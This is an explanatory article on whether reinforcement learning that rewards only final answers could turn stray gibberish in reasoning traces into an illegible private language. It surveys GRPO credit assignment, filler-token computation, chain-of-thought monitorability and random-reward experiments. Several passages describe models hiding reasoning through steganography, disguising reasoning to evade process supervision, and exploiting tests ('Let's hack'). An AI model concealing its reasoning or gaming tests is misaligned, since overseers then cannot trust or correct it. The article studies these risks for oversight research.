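# How reinforcement learning on chain-of-thought can reward gibberish that then becomes a private working language

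## How a reasoning model is trained by rewarding only its final answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or trace, before it gives an answer. Reasoning models date from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes it more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward for an attempt depends on the final answer, not on how the trace reads.

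Since 2024 some researchers have suspected that this freedom could lead a model to reason in a language nobody else can read. When meaningless text appears by accident in the trace of a successful attempt, training reinforces it along with the rest. If that happens often enough, producing the text becomes a habit, and the model might later start using it to reason. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the model is trained.

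### Tokens, sampling and working memory

A language model processes text in tokens, which are small units such as words or parts of words. An English token is about four characters long on average. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Picking at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and above 1 the output becomes more varied and less coherent.

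Training by trial and error needs some randomness, because identical attempts would give it nothing to compare. But that randomness also means the model sometimes produces an odd token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek lowered the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1 to 0.7 in a late stage of training its reasoning model R1, because higher settings led to incoherent text.

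The trace matters because of how the network is built. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it worked out for earlier tokens, but the only thing that travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom is the token the model has just written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. The paper compares the trace to working memory. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers can write down the partial products and read them back when it adds them up.

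Each written token gives the model another pass of computation and leaves a record that later passes can use. Neither function strictly requires that a human be able to read the token. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could conceivably use tokens with meanings quite different from their ordinary ones, which people could not decode.

### One round of training

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, given a prompt *p*, writes a trace *z* and then an answer *a*. A reward *R* is computed from *a*, so the trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. Training adjusts the model to increase the average of *R* over many prompts.

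DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, in this way. For each maths problem with a known answer, the model sampled 16 rollouts at temperature 1. A rollout is one complete attempt, including both the reasoning trace and the answer. A program compared each final answer with the reference and awarded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. No part of the reward depended on what the reasoning said.

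The next step turns rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is a measure of how much better it did than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts reach the right answer, the group's average reward is 0.25, ignoring the formatting reward. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a success on a problem the model usually fails counts for more than a failure. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing about solving it, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

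The final step updates the model by raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If that advantage is +1.7, the line that solved the problem gets +1.7, and so do an abandoned false start, a "hmm", and any stray word sampled by chance. Working out which tokens earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and this method doesn't address it within a rollout.

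The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a substitute for proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less computing power. PPO, an older algorithm, also trains a second network, the value model, to estimate at each point in a rollout how much reward to expect from there on. This lets PPO give each token its own signal, whereas GRPO, as *FIPO* (2026) describes it, gives every token in a rollout the same credit regardless of what it contributed. In principle, a good value model's estimate would not change after a stray word that had no effect on the chance of success, but accurate estimates are hard to learn when the only reward arrives at the end. DeepSeek adds that long traces make this harder still, because a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial trace is a poor guide to the result.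 PPO therefore offers some protection against rewarding useless tokens, but it is probably not dependable.

One round of training changes the model very little, so any effect on stray tokens builds up over many rounds. Each update to R1-Zero used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in total, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or more than five million rollouts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

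### What holds the language in place

Two parts of training tend to keep traces close to ordinary language. One is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The trainers keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference and subtract from the objective an amount that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty's purpose as preventing excessive drift. Gibberish should incur a large penalty, since a model that has just been trained on ordinary text would rarely produce it.

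How strongly the penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the reference copy depends on the settings, which have been loose. The penalty's coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, nominally forty times smaller. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 updates, because the model could move a long way from where it began over thousands of updates and the company wanted to leave it room to explore. Updating the reference this way limits how fast the model drifts but does little to limit how far it drifts in total.

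The other part of training is supervised fine-tuning, in which trainers show the model prompts paired with good responses and raise the probability of those responses. The model picks up the style of the examples as well as their content. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it thought human patterns of reasoning might limit the model, and the resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, it fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning and later added a reward for staying in one language. Training on outcomes alone is an extreme case, and in the models that companies release, something besides the outcome reward usually influences the traces too.

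### Legible, faithful, monitorable

"Readable" can mean several things, and a trace can have one of the relevant properties without the others.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility, or how well a reader can follow the text, from 0 to 4. Gibberish or text in a language other than the prompt's gets a 0, and text that is easy to follow throughout gets a 4. Legibility is separate from soundness, so a muddled, rambling trace in plain English can get a 4, while a sound proof written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, fails even though every step is there.

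A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The standard test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B and its trace presents a derivation without mentioning the expert, the trace is legible but unfaithful. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace acknowledged this in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These figures also depend on how the cases are classified, and Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

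Monitorability is whether an observer can use a model's reasoning trace to detect a particular behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied an OpenAI model that had learned two tricks during training for passing software tests without doing the work. A second model caught 60% of the instances of these tricks when it saw only the first model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the traces.

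*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues against inferring one of these properties from another. In one of its experiments, a jury of three language models graded a reasoning model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had everything it needed in legible form: the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. It still matched the human grade only 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

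If the gibberish became a private working language, the model's reasoning trace would be faithful but illegible. It would contain the model's real reasoning, but a reader could not understand it.

### Why anyone expects traces to be readable

Safety researchers want readable traces because they can show a model's plans before or while it acts on them. Korbak and colleagues point out that when models exploit a flaw in a test or sabotage a task, their traces often contain explicit statements of this, such as "Let's hack". Traces can also give early signs that a model is pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or show that it has detected that it is being tested. Baker and colleagues also monitored traces during training, which helped them find and fix bugs in the training environments.

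There is a fairly good argument that a model's reasoning will be readable even if training rewards only the final answer. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has learned to predict enormous quantities of human text. It learned to reason from people's written reasoning, so the traces most likely to lead it to a right answer are in human language and about the problem at hand. Baker and colleagues argue that if such traces are the most useful, reinforcement learning will strengthen them. Korbak and colleagues describe a strong "natural language prior" left over from pretraining. Measurements from 2025 fit the argument. Emmons and colleagues used a language model to grade the traces of five reasoning models on difficult tasks, and average legibility was between 97% and just under 100% of the maximum score. However, they graded only traces that ended in a correct answer, so the result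 does not cover text the models produced when they were stuck.

The argument is weaker for future models. Korbak and colleagues warn that traces may drift away from legible English as developers put more computing power into outcome-based training, because human-written or human-judged data then has less influence on the model. William Merrill, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, says more bluntly in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

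There is also a gap in the argument as it stands. It gives a reason why useful, readable steps should be reinforced. It gives no reason why useless, unreadable tokens sitting next to them should disappear, and under GRPO both receive the same advantage. The hypothesis starts from this gap and makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Training reinforces gibberish. Tokens that no competent reader can interpret turn up in rollouts with correct answers, and the update makes them more likely even though they did nothing to produce the answer.
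- The gibberish persists. It stays in the traces as training goes on, despite also turning up in failed rollouts and despite the pull of the KL penalty and of ordinary language. If things stopped here the traces would be cluttered, but there would be no hidden reasoning in the clutter.
- The gibberish acquires a use. The model comes to store information in these tokens and to rely on it, so that changing or deleting them lowers the chance of a correct answer, while outsiders remain unable to decode them. Only then would the model have a private working language.

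## Up to late 2024: language drift, filler tokens and the first statement of the idea

In 2017, several years before reasoning models existed, researchers trained agents to negotiate with each other and found that rewarding them could move their language away from English. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers asked whether a model can benefit from meaningless filler tokens. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong combined the two ideas in autumn 2024 in an argument with four short steps, and replies objected to nearly every step.

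### Negotiating agents whose English drifted

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Facebook's AI laboratory to haggle in English. Two agents had to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each was given its own private values for the items, which totalled 10 points for the whole pool. After exchanging messages, each agent separately stated how the items would be divided. If the two statements matched, each agent scored the value of the items it received. Otherwise, both scored zero.

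The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people whom the researchers had recruited online. They wrote fluently but were too willing to compromise. Lewis and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, in which an agent negotiated with another agent and its reward was its score. Each word the agent had written received credit according to a rule that amounts to this:

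credit = 0.95^*k* × (score − average score)

Here *k* is the number of words between that word and the end of the conversation. The second factor is close to the advantage in GRPO. The first factor shrinks the credit for earlier words, so a word 20 places from the end gets about 36% as much credit as the last word. This discount depends only on position, so a stray "ok" beside the decisive offer gets almost the same credit as the offer. No part of the reward depended on whether the messages were good English.

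When training updated both negotiators, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this only briefly and print no samples, so readers can't tell whether the agents' words had taken on new meanings or had just become sloppy. To counter the drift, they froze one negotiator after imitation training, so that the learner always faced a partner trained only on human English. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

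This mostly kept the language from drifting. One measure of drift is perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text that people wrote. It was 5.47 for the agent trained only to imitate people and 5.86 for the agent also trained with reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues caution that the gap may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. They also read the messages that didn't appear in the training data and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent.

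Their strongest negotiator, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, kept one odd habit. It would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which its human partners found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way tend to come at the end, and the other side rarely negotiates further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned this association and used the phrases to get its offers accepted, but they did not test this. If they are right, the model was choosing English phrases because they were associated with success, regardless of what the phrases mean.

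The negotiation result makes drift under reward plausible, but it is weak evidence about how far a large pretrained model would drift. The frozen partner presumably helped because a message it couldn't interpret was unlikely to lead to a deal. A reasoning model has no such partner. It both writes and reads the trace, so every update changes the writer and the reader together, as in the setup where the 2017 agents drifted. However, those agents had learned all their English from fewer than 6,000 short dialogues. A modern model has a much stronger tendency to write ordinary language, and the KL penalty and supervised fine-tuning can do roughly what the interleaved supervised updates did in 2017.

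### Whether a model can compute behind a row of dots

Unlike the negotiating agents' language, which had to convey a message, filler tokens carry none. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, considered the possibility that a chain of thought helps only because its tokens give the model extra passes of computation. In that case, reading the words would tell an overseer little about how the model reached its answer. The natural test is to replace the chain of thought with a row of dots and see whether accuracy holds up.

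*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises 2023 results from Lanham's group and another researcher, Sachan. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two commercial models of the time, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. Any gain these models got from a chain of thought therefore came from its words.

Pfau and colleagues thought these tests might have used the wrong problems and that larger models might behave differently. They built two artificial tasks on which dots should help. In the first, called 3SUM, the model receives a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the last three numbers give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the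 second.

The difficulty is that the number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while a layer of a transformer compares its inputs only in pairs. Dots offer a way round this:

- In one layer, each dot looks at one pair of inputs and computes their sum.
- In the next layer, each dot looks for a third input that brings its sum to zero.
- The answer token then looks across all the dots to see whether any of them found one.

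A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, so 66 dots would be enough to check them all at once. The sums exist only in the network's internal activity, so a reader sees only dots.

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs in a list add up to zero. Matching two numbers is easy, so Pfau and colleagues made the task harder by shifting all the digits by one of ten sets of random offsets. They revealed which set they had used only at the end of the list, so the model couldn't work ahead while reading. The filler was the list itself, repeated with dots in between, imitating a chatbot that restates a question before answering it.

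They trained a small transformer from scratch on these tasks. It had 34 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of the day. With filler, it reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM and 94% on 2SUM-Transform. Without filler, it failed to solve either task, even with five times as many training steps on 3SUM. Filler also helped more as the 3SUM lists got longer, up to the maximum of 12 numbers. A transformer can therefore do useful computation while it outputs meaningless tokens.

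Teaching the model to do so was hard. The training data mixed examples that had dots in the middle with examples that had a worked solution there. The worked solutions had to list every pairwise sum in a fixed order, so that no step depended on an earlier one and separate dots could take over separate steps. Pfau and colleagues also tried solutions closer to the way people reason, in which the result of one step determines what to work out next, but the model did not learn to use dots effectively from those. They conclude that learning to use filler "requires specific, dense supervision to converge". Outcome-based reinforcement learning provides one reward for an entire attempt, which is close to the opposite.

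### What filler cannot do

Even a model that has learned to use dots can use them only to do more computation in parallel, not to carry out a longer series of steps. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a simple explanation in the LessWrong post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) and the comments beneath it. When a model with *n* layers writes a trace of *m* tokens, each token feeds back into the bottom of the network, so the trace allows a chain of up to *m* × *n* steps, each depending on the one before. A commenter suggested that with dots the limit would fall to *m* + *n*, but according to nostalgebraist it falls to *n*. When the number of dots is fixed, the whole trace is known in advance, so the model can process the prompt and all the dots in a single pass. For a trace of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers, the limit is 60 dependent steps instead of 60,000.

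Computer scientists state the same limit using TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Roughly, these are problems that split into many parts which a machine can work on simultaneously. A transformer that answers immediately is confined to this class. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots is too, as long as the number of dots also grows at most polynomially, because extra dots make the equivalent circuit larger but no deeper. A sufficiently long written chain of thought takes a transformer beyond TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues give examples of problems that need this, such as working out the combined effect of a series of reshufflings or deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network.

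Dots probably do let a model solve more problems within TC⁰. Many problems involve deciding whether any *k* items in a list satisfy some condition, and a model with about *n*^*k* dots, where *n* is now the length of the list, could use them to check the combinations. 3SUM was a promising choice because it is a problem of this kind.

Some problems inside the class may still be impractical to solve with dots alone. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A model that writes out its reasoning can keep a running answer and flip it each time it reads a one, so the trace need be only about as long as the string. The paper proves that with dots alone, the trace would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length. The proof applies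 to a simplified transformer whose attention heads each attend to a single position, so it does not carry over directly to the models that companies build. The paper also reports an experiment in which dots did not enable a transformer to learn parity on longer strings.

These results are relevant to gibberish because they don't depend on the filler being dots. Pfau and colleagues note that "Lorem ipsum", the printers' dummy text, would work as well, provided that the model needs little of its capacity to produce it. Gibberish that a model habitually produces might therefore become useful as filler, but it would not be a private working language in the sense of carrying information. Deleting the gibberish should lower accuracy in either case, but replacing it with other junk of the same length should make little difference unless it is a language. The distinction also matters for safety,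 because a model cannot use filler to carry a long argument from one step to the next.

### Four steps in a comment

nostalgebraist's post came out shortly after OpenAI released o1. It was a complaint that researchers had become too ready to dismiss chains of thought as untrustworthy. Lanham and colleagues had also tested whether models rely on their traces by cutting the traces short or inserting mistakes, and they found that on some tasks the models did not use the trace at all. nostalgebraist thinks such tests show less than people assume. If an experimenter edits a trace to argue that Parisians speak Italian and the model answers "French" anyway, the test counts the model as unfaithful, although it may simply know better. On easy questions the trace is not needed. (That has an awkward consequence for the readability of traces, since if a model will get the answer right whatever it writes,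 a reward for right answers gives it no reason to write sense.)

On hard questions, nostalgebraist expects readable traces because long calculations have to pass through the trace and human language is what the model knows best. Korbak and colleagues later gave much the same reasons. nostalgebraist accepts that a model might learn steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text), but only if training gave it strong enough incentives.

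A commenter under the post replied that no special incentive is necessary, because human language is not a perfectly efficient medium for thought to begin with. The commenter had collected several cases in which o1 had displayed text that made no sense in context, and thought this unsurprising in a model whose training optimised only the final answer. The comment then lays out a process:

1. The model sometimes produces gibberish in its chain of thought, simply because it isn't robust.
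2. Training reinforces the gibberish.
3. The model learns to use it, just as it learns to use dots.
4. If training goes on for long enough, the chain of thought fills up with untranslatable tokens, even though the model isn't trying to hide anything.

The commenter also guessed that this kind of gibberish is a more native format of thought for a language model than an imitation of a person thinking aloud.

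This account does not require a model to have goals or to know that anyone is reading. In most earlier worries about hidden reasoning, a model conceals its thoughts because something rewards concealment, but this problem could arise even if a developer avoided every incentive to hide.

The comment only sketches an argument, and its steps vary in strength. The second is the best supported, because the usual training methods spread credit over every token in a successful attempt. But the comment does not explain why gibberish would survive the failed attempts in which it also appears. The third step relies on a comparison that, in 2024, was evidence against the argument, because commercial models had shown no benefit from dots and the small transformer that did benefit had needed carefully designed training data. nostalgebraist had already made this point in a post, describing the necessary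 training as "special" and "fiddly".

There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. Dots are interchangeable, so a model that uses gibberish as it would use dots does not need one nonsense word to differ from another. For the tokens to be *untranslatable*, they must mean something, so different tokens would have to come to stand for different things. The comment does not describe how that would happen, and a fuller account of how such a code might form did not appear until October 2025.

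In another comment under the same post, Max Nadeau of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy adapted a division from Lanham and colleagues to separate three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In the first, the trace plays no part in producing the answer. In the second, the model calculates in parallel while it writes, as in the experiments with dots. In the third, which he called steganography or encoded serial reasoning, the model's choice of words carries intermediate results that an ordinary reader can't see. Nadeau thought the third kind was the most dangerous, because only it would let a model form long, complex plans out of view or pass messages to other copies of itself.

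Nadeau could point to one demonstration that a model can reason in code. Roger and colleagues took a model that was too weak to learn a question-answering task without a chain of thought, and trained it to do the task with a chain of thought that encoded the useful information. Because they trained the model to do this deliberately, the experiment leaves open whether a model would invent a code. They also found that paraphrasing the chain of thought defeated every coding scheme they tried, but Nadeau doubted that such a simple defence would survive strong optimisation against it. He suspected that o1 was already reasoning in code to some extent, because of oddities like those the first commenter had collected, though he acknowledged that there was no clear evidence of a model developing such a code by itself.

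### Whether o1 had produced gibberish at all

The first replies to the four-step comment were about its evidence. OpenAI showed users a model-generated summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the chain of thought itself. One commenter argued that the strange passages were probably quirks of the summarising model, which was likely a weak one. The few genuine o1 traces that OpenAI had published contained no gibberish and sounded strikingly human, with a lot of "hmm" and "wait a minute".

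The original commenter was not persuaded, arguing that summarising models misunderstand things but don't usually insert irrelevant material. The commenter had seen models get a physics paper wrong, but never start writing about anime in the middle of summarising it. An error in the underlying trace seemed more likely.

Other participants suspected ordinary software faults. One observed that in the examples, a single step didn't follow from what came before, and the rest of the reasoning made sense without it. This resembled an earlier bug in which ChatGPT had shown people parts of other users' conversations. Another participant suggested that the servers had handled two requests at once and one had overwritten the other's data. The same participant thought one of the examples was a sensible step in the wrong language rather than gibberish.

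None of them could check, because OpenAI did not release the traces. The software explanation fits a single foreign step in an otherwise coherent trace fairly well, and better than the conjecture does. If training had reinforced gibberish for some time, we would expect the gibberish to recur in recognisable forms, not to look like a fragment of someone else's conversation. The o1 examples are therefore poor evidence for even the first of the four steps. They also come from a finished product, and how a model writes after training cannot show that training made it write that way.

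### Whether supervising each step would prevent it

The second objection in the same reply was that o1's training had probably included process supervision, since OpenAI had shown an interest in it. In process supervision, developers reward the individual steps of a chain of thought as well as the answer. A separate model, the process reward model, is trained on human or machine judgements of whether reasoning steps are valid, and then scores each step written by the model being trained. A step therefore doesn't earn reward just by appearing in an attempt that reached the right answer. Gibberish should score poorly, because the process reward model has never learned the private vocabulary of the model that wrote it.

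The original commenter countered with OpenAI's explanation for hiding the traces, which said that OpenAI could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought because it wanted the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered. The commenter read this as a denial that OpenAI had supervised the steps. Another participant pointed out that the statement is narrower. A company could avoid training a model to think politely, or in line with its policies, and still reward steps for being on the right track.

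Commenters in the thread could not determine what OpenAI had done. This matters less for the conjecture in general, because some developers, including DeepSeek with R1-Zero, have certainly trained models without process supervision. The objection is a good reason to expect less gibberish only when developers use process supervision.

The commenter also answered that process supervision penalises the illegible text but may not penalise the thinking that produced it. A model might learn to keep the thinking and write presentable text in place of the gibberish, which would leave its overseers worse off. How serious this danger is depends on how far the four steps have gone. While the gibberish is a useless by-product, there is no thinking behind it to conceal, and a penalty should remove it. Once the model relies on the gibberish, removing it reduces accuracy, so training could reward disguising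 it instead. On this reasoning, a developer who wants to use process supervision should do so from the start.

Another participant added that the judge should be a different model from the one being trained. A judge with the same habits as the model in training might understand its jargon and accept it.

### Pressure for short traces

The four-step comment ended with a second route to unreadable reasoning, which it called economic. Each token costs money to generate. If developers reward a model for using fewer tokens, it may learn to skip or compress steps, and eventually to pack more meaning into each token than English allows.

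The person who replied accepted that this could happen but saw little sign of such pressure in 2024. o1 was already very wordy, OpenAI seemed to want it to think for hours or days, and the price per token had been falling. The commenter conceded that this might be true for now. Another participant noted that shorter traces still save computing power, which gives developers a lasting reason to ask for them.

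Accidental reinforcement starts with tokens that do nothing, and it works only while those tokens don't lower the reward, whereas pressure for brevity packs more meaning into tokens that are already useful. A length penalty should therefore work against accidental reinforcement, because useless tokens are the easiest to cut. Accidental reinforcement would at first produce long traces containing junk that could be deleted without harm, while compression would produce short, dense traces in which nearly every token mattered. Later training experiments, such as those in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, accordingly varied length limits as one setting among several.

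## Early 2025: how reward can reinforce tokens that do nothing

GRPO credits every token in a successful rollout equally, so a stray word that appears in one becomes more likely. Each successful rollout without the word makes it a little less likely. If the word does nothing, these two effects cancel on average, so something else must favor gibberish for it to spread. The claim that training reinforces gibberish looked like the safest of the four steps in the 2024 comment because of the first effect, but it leaves out the second.

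Experiments with random rewards in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what that help could be. According to a LessWrong post from April 2025, useless text can also end up in a trace because it was useful earlier in training.

### One update, worked through

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. "Policy" is the field's word for the model's probabilities of writing each token. Leaving out refinements, the update is:

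change in weights = step size × Σ over rollouts [ advantage × Σ over tokens ∇ log π(token | preceding text) ]

Here π is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that token more likely, and a negative advantage reverses that direction.

Suppose that at some point in each trace the model writes a filler word with probability 0.5. It attempts a problem eight times and gets four right. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

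The network holds its preference for the filler as a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability *p*. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this score is 1 − *p* when the model writes the filler and −*p* when it doesn't. With *p* at 0.5, these are +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying by the advantages and adding up the eight rollouts gives the total push on the logit:

| Rollouts with filler | Correct, with filler | Correct, without | Wrong, with filler | Wrong, without | Total push |
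|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 1 wrong | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | **+2** |
| 2 correct, 2 wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | **0** |
| 1 correct, 3 wrong | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | **−2** |

The total equals the number of correct rollouts that contain the filler minus the number of wrong ones that do. If the filler doesn't affect success, any uneven split is due to chance. There are 70 equally likely ways to place four fillers among eight rollouts. Of these, 36 split the fillers evenly between correct and wrong rollouts, 17 put more in the correct ones, and 17 put more in the wrong ones.

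### Why a useless token gets no push on average

The same thing holds for any token and any probability. Take a point in a trace where the choice of the next token has no effect on the reward, given the text before it. The average advantage is then some number *c*, whichever token the model picks. The expected update from this point is each token's probability, times *c*, times the gradient of its log-probability, added up over all possible tokens:

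Σ π(token) × *c* × ∇ log π(token) = *c* × Σ ∇π(token) = *c* × ∇(1) = 0

The first step holds because π × ∇ log π equals ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities always sum to one, so changing the weights can't change their total.

For example, suppose the model writes a stray word 1% of the time. When it does and the rollout succeeds, the update pushes the word's logit up with a strength of 0.99 times the advantage. When it succeeds without the word, the update pushes the logit down with a strength of 0.01 times the advantage. The downward pushes are 99 times as common, so the two balance on average.

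The number *c* doesn't have to be zero. A stray word in a proof that was going to succeed anyway has a positive average advantage, but the expected update to its probability is still zero. So even in rollouts that are already going well, training reinforces gibberish on average only if the choice to write it affects what happens afterwards.

This also explains why gibberish would survive the failed attempts in which it appears, which the 2024 comment left open. If the gibberish is useless, failures don't remove it on average, and successes don't entrench it either.

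The result assumes on-policy training, in which the model being updated is the same one that wrote the rollouts. It also covers only the update from the useless token itself. Updates from useful tokens elsewhere change the same weights, and they could make an unrelated odd habit more or less common as a side effect. I know of no general reason why they would make gibberish more common, but the algebra doesn't rule it out.

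### Luck

Even though the pushes average zero, each one still moves the logit. In the example with eight rollouts and a filler probability of 0.5, the push from a single group typically has a size of about 1.4 in either direction, and the logit drifts randomly over many groups. The pushes get smaller as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so if chance makes the filler very common or very rare, it tends to stay that way for a long time.

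Any particular piece of gibberish is unlikely to become common this way. It starts out rare, when the random pushes are weak, and the KL penalty, if there is one, pulls it back towards the reference model. But a model can produce many different stray tokens, and only a few need to be reinforced by chance for odd patterns to appear in its traces. We would then expect different training runs to produce different gibberish.

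### Random rewards as a test case

When rewards are random, nothing the model writes affects them, so every token is useless in the sense above. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training on such rewards can still raise a model's accuracy, although on-policy training should leave the model roughly where it was, apart from luck. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

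Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that they never run. Training with uninformative or wrong rewards also increased how often they did this, from 65% to over 90%.

With random rewards, the expected advantage of any response is zero, because a random reward of 0 penalises code as often as a random reward of 1 reinforces it. The presenters of a talk on the work, whose slides are also called *Spurious Rewards* (2025), therefore rejected the explanation that random rewards reinforce code because it appears in most rollouts and so receives most of them. The rejected explanation has the same form as the usual argument about gibberish.

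They blamed clipping instead. Trainers usually sample a batch of rollouts and then make several updates with it, so after the first update the rollouts come from a slightly older model. GRPO and PPO correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. To keep the updates stable, they also clip this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. With that range, the rollouts stop pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stop pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

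Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping limits only the token's fall, at 0.68, and the net effect is to push an already likely token upwards. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. When the researchers removed clipping, results varied more between runs and there was little or no improvement on average.

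Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing algorithms. Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely, left performance roughly unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. The researchers then tested a problem without language, a choice between two options with the same average reward. The plain policy gradient favoured neither option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever had been more likely at the start.

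That last experiment resembles the choice between writing a filler word and leaving it out. It suggests that while gibberish is rare, clipping works against it, because the model is then more likely to leave it out. If something else has already made the gibberish common, clipping could help keep it common.

Researchers still disagree about how much clipping explains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive bounds on the clipping bias and argue that it is too small to teach the model anything by itself. They find that clipping lowers the model's entropy, concentrating probability on fewer outputs. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* finds that the lower clipping limit raises entropy while the upper limit reduces it, and that with standard settings the upper limit has the larger effect, even when rewards are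 purely random.

Researchers also disagree about the accuracy gains. Shao and colleagues often saw none in two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but Chen and colleagues report similar gains in Llama models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, suggests that Qwen's training data may have included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and its gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. The review treats the question as open.

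Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* how much luck can affect training results. They took two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. They trained each checkpoint 16 times on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% accuracy to 80.0% in its best run, but gained only 4.5 points on average. The earlier checkpoint never finished above 9.5%.

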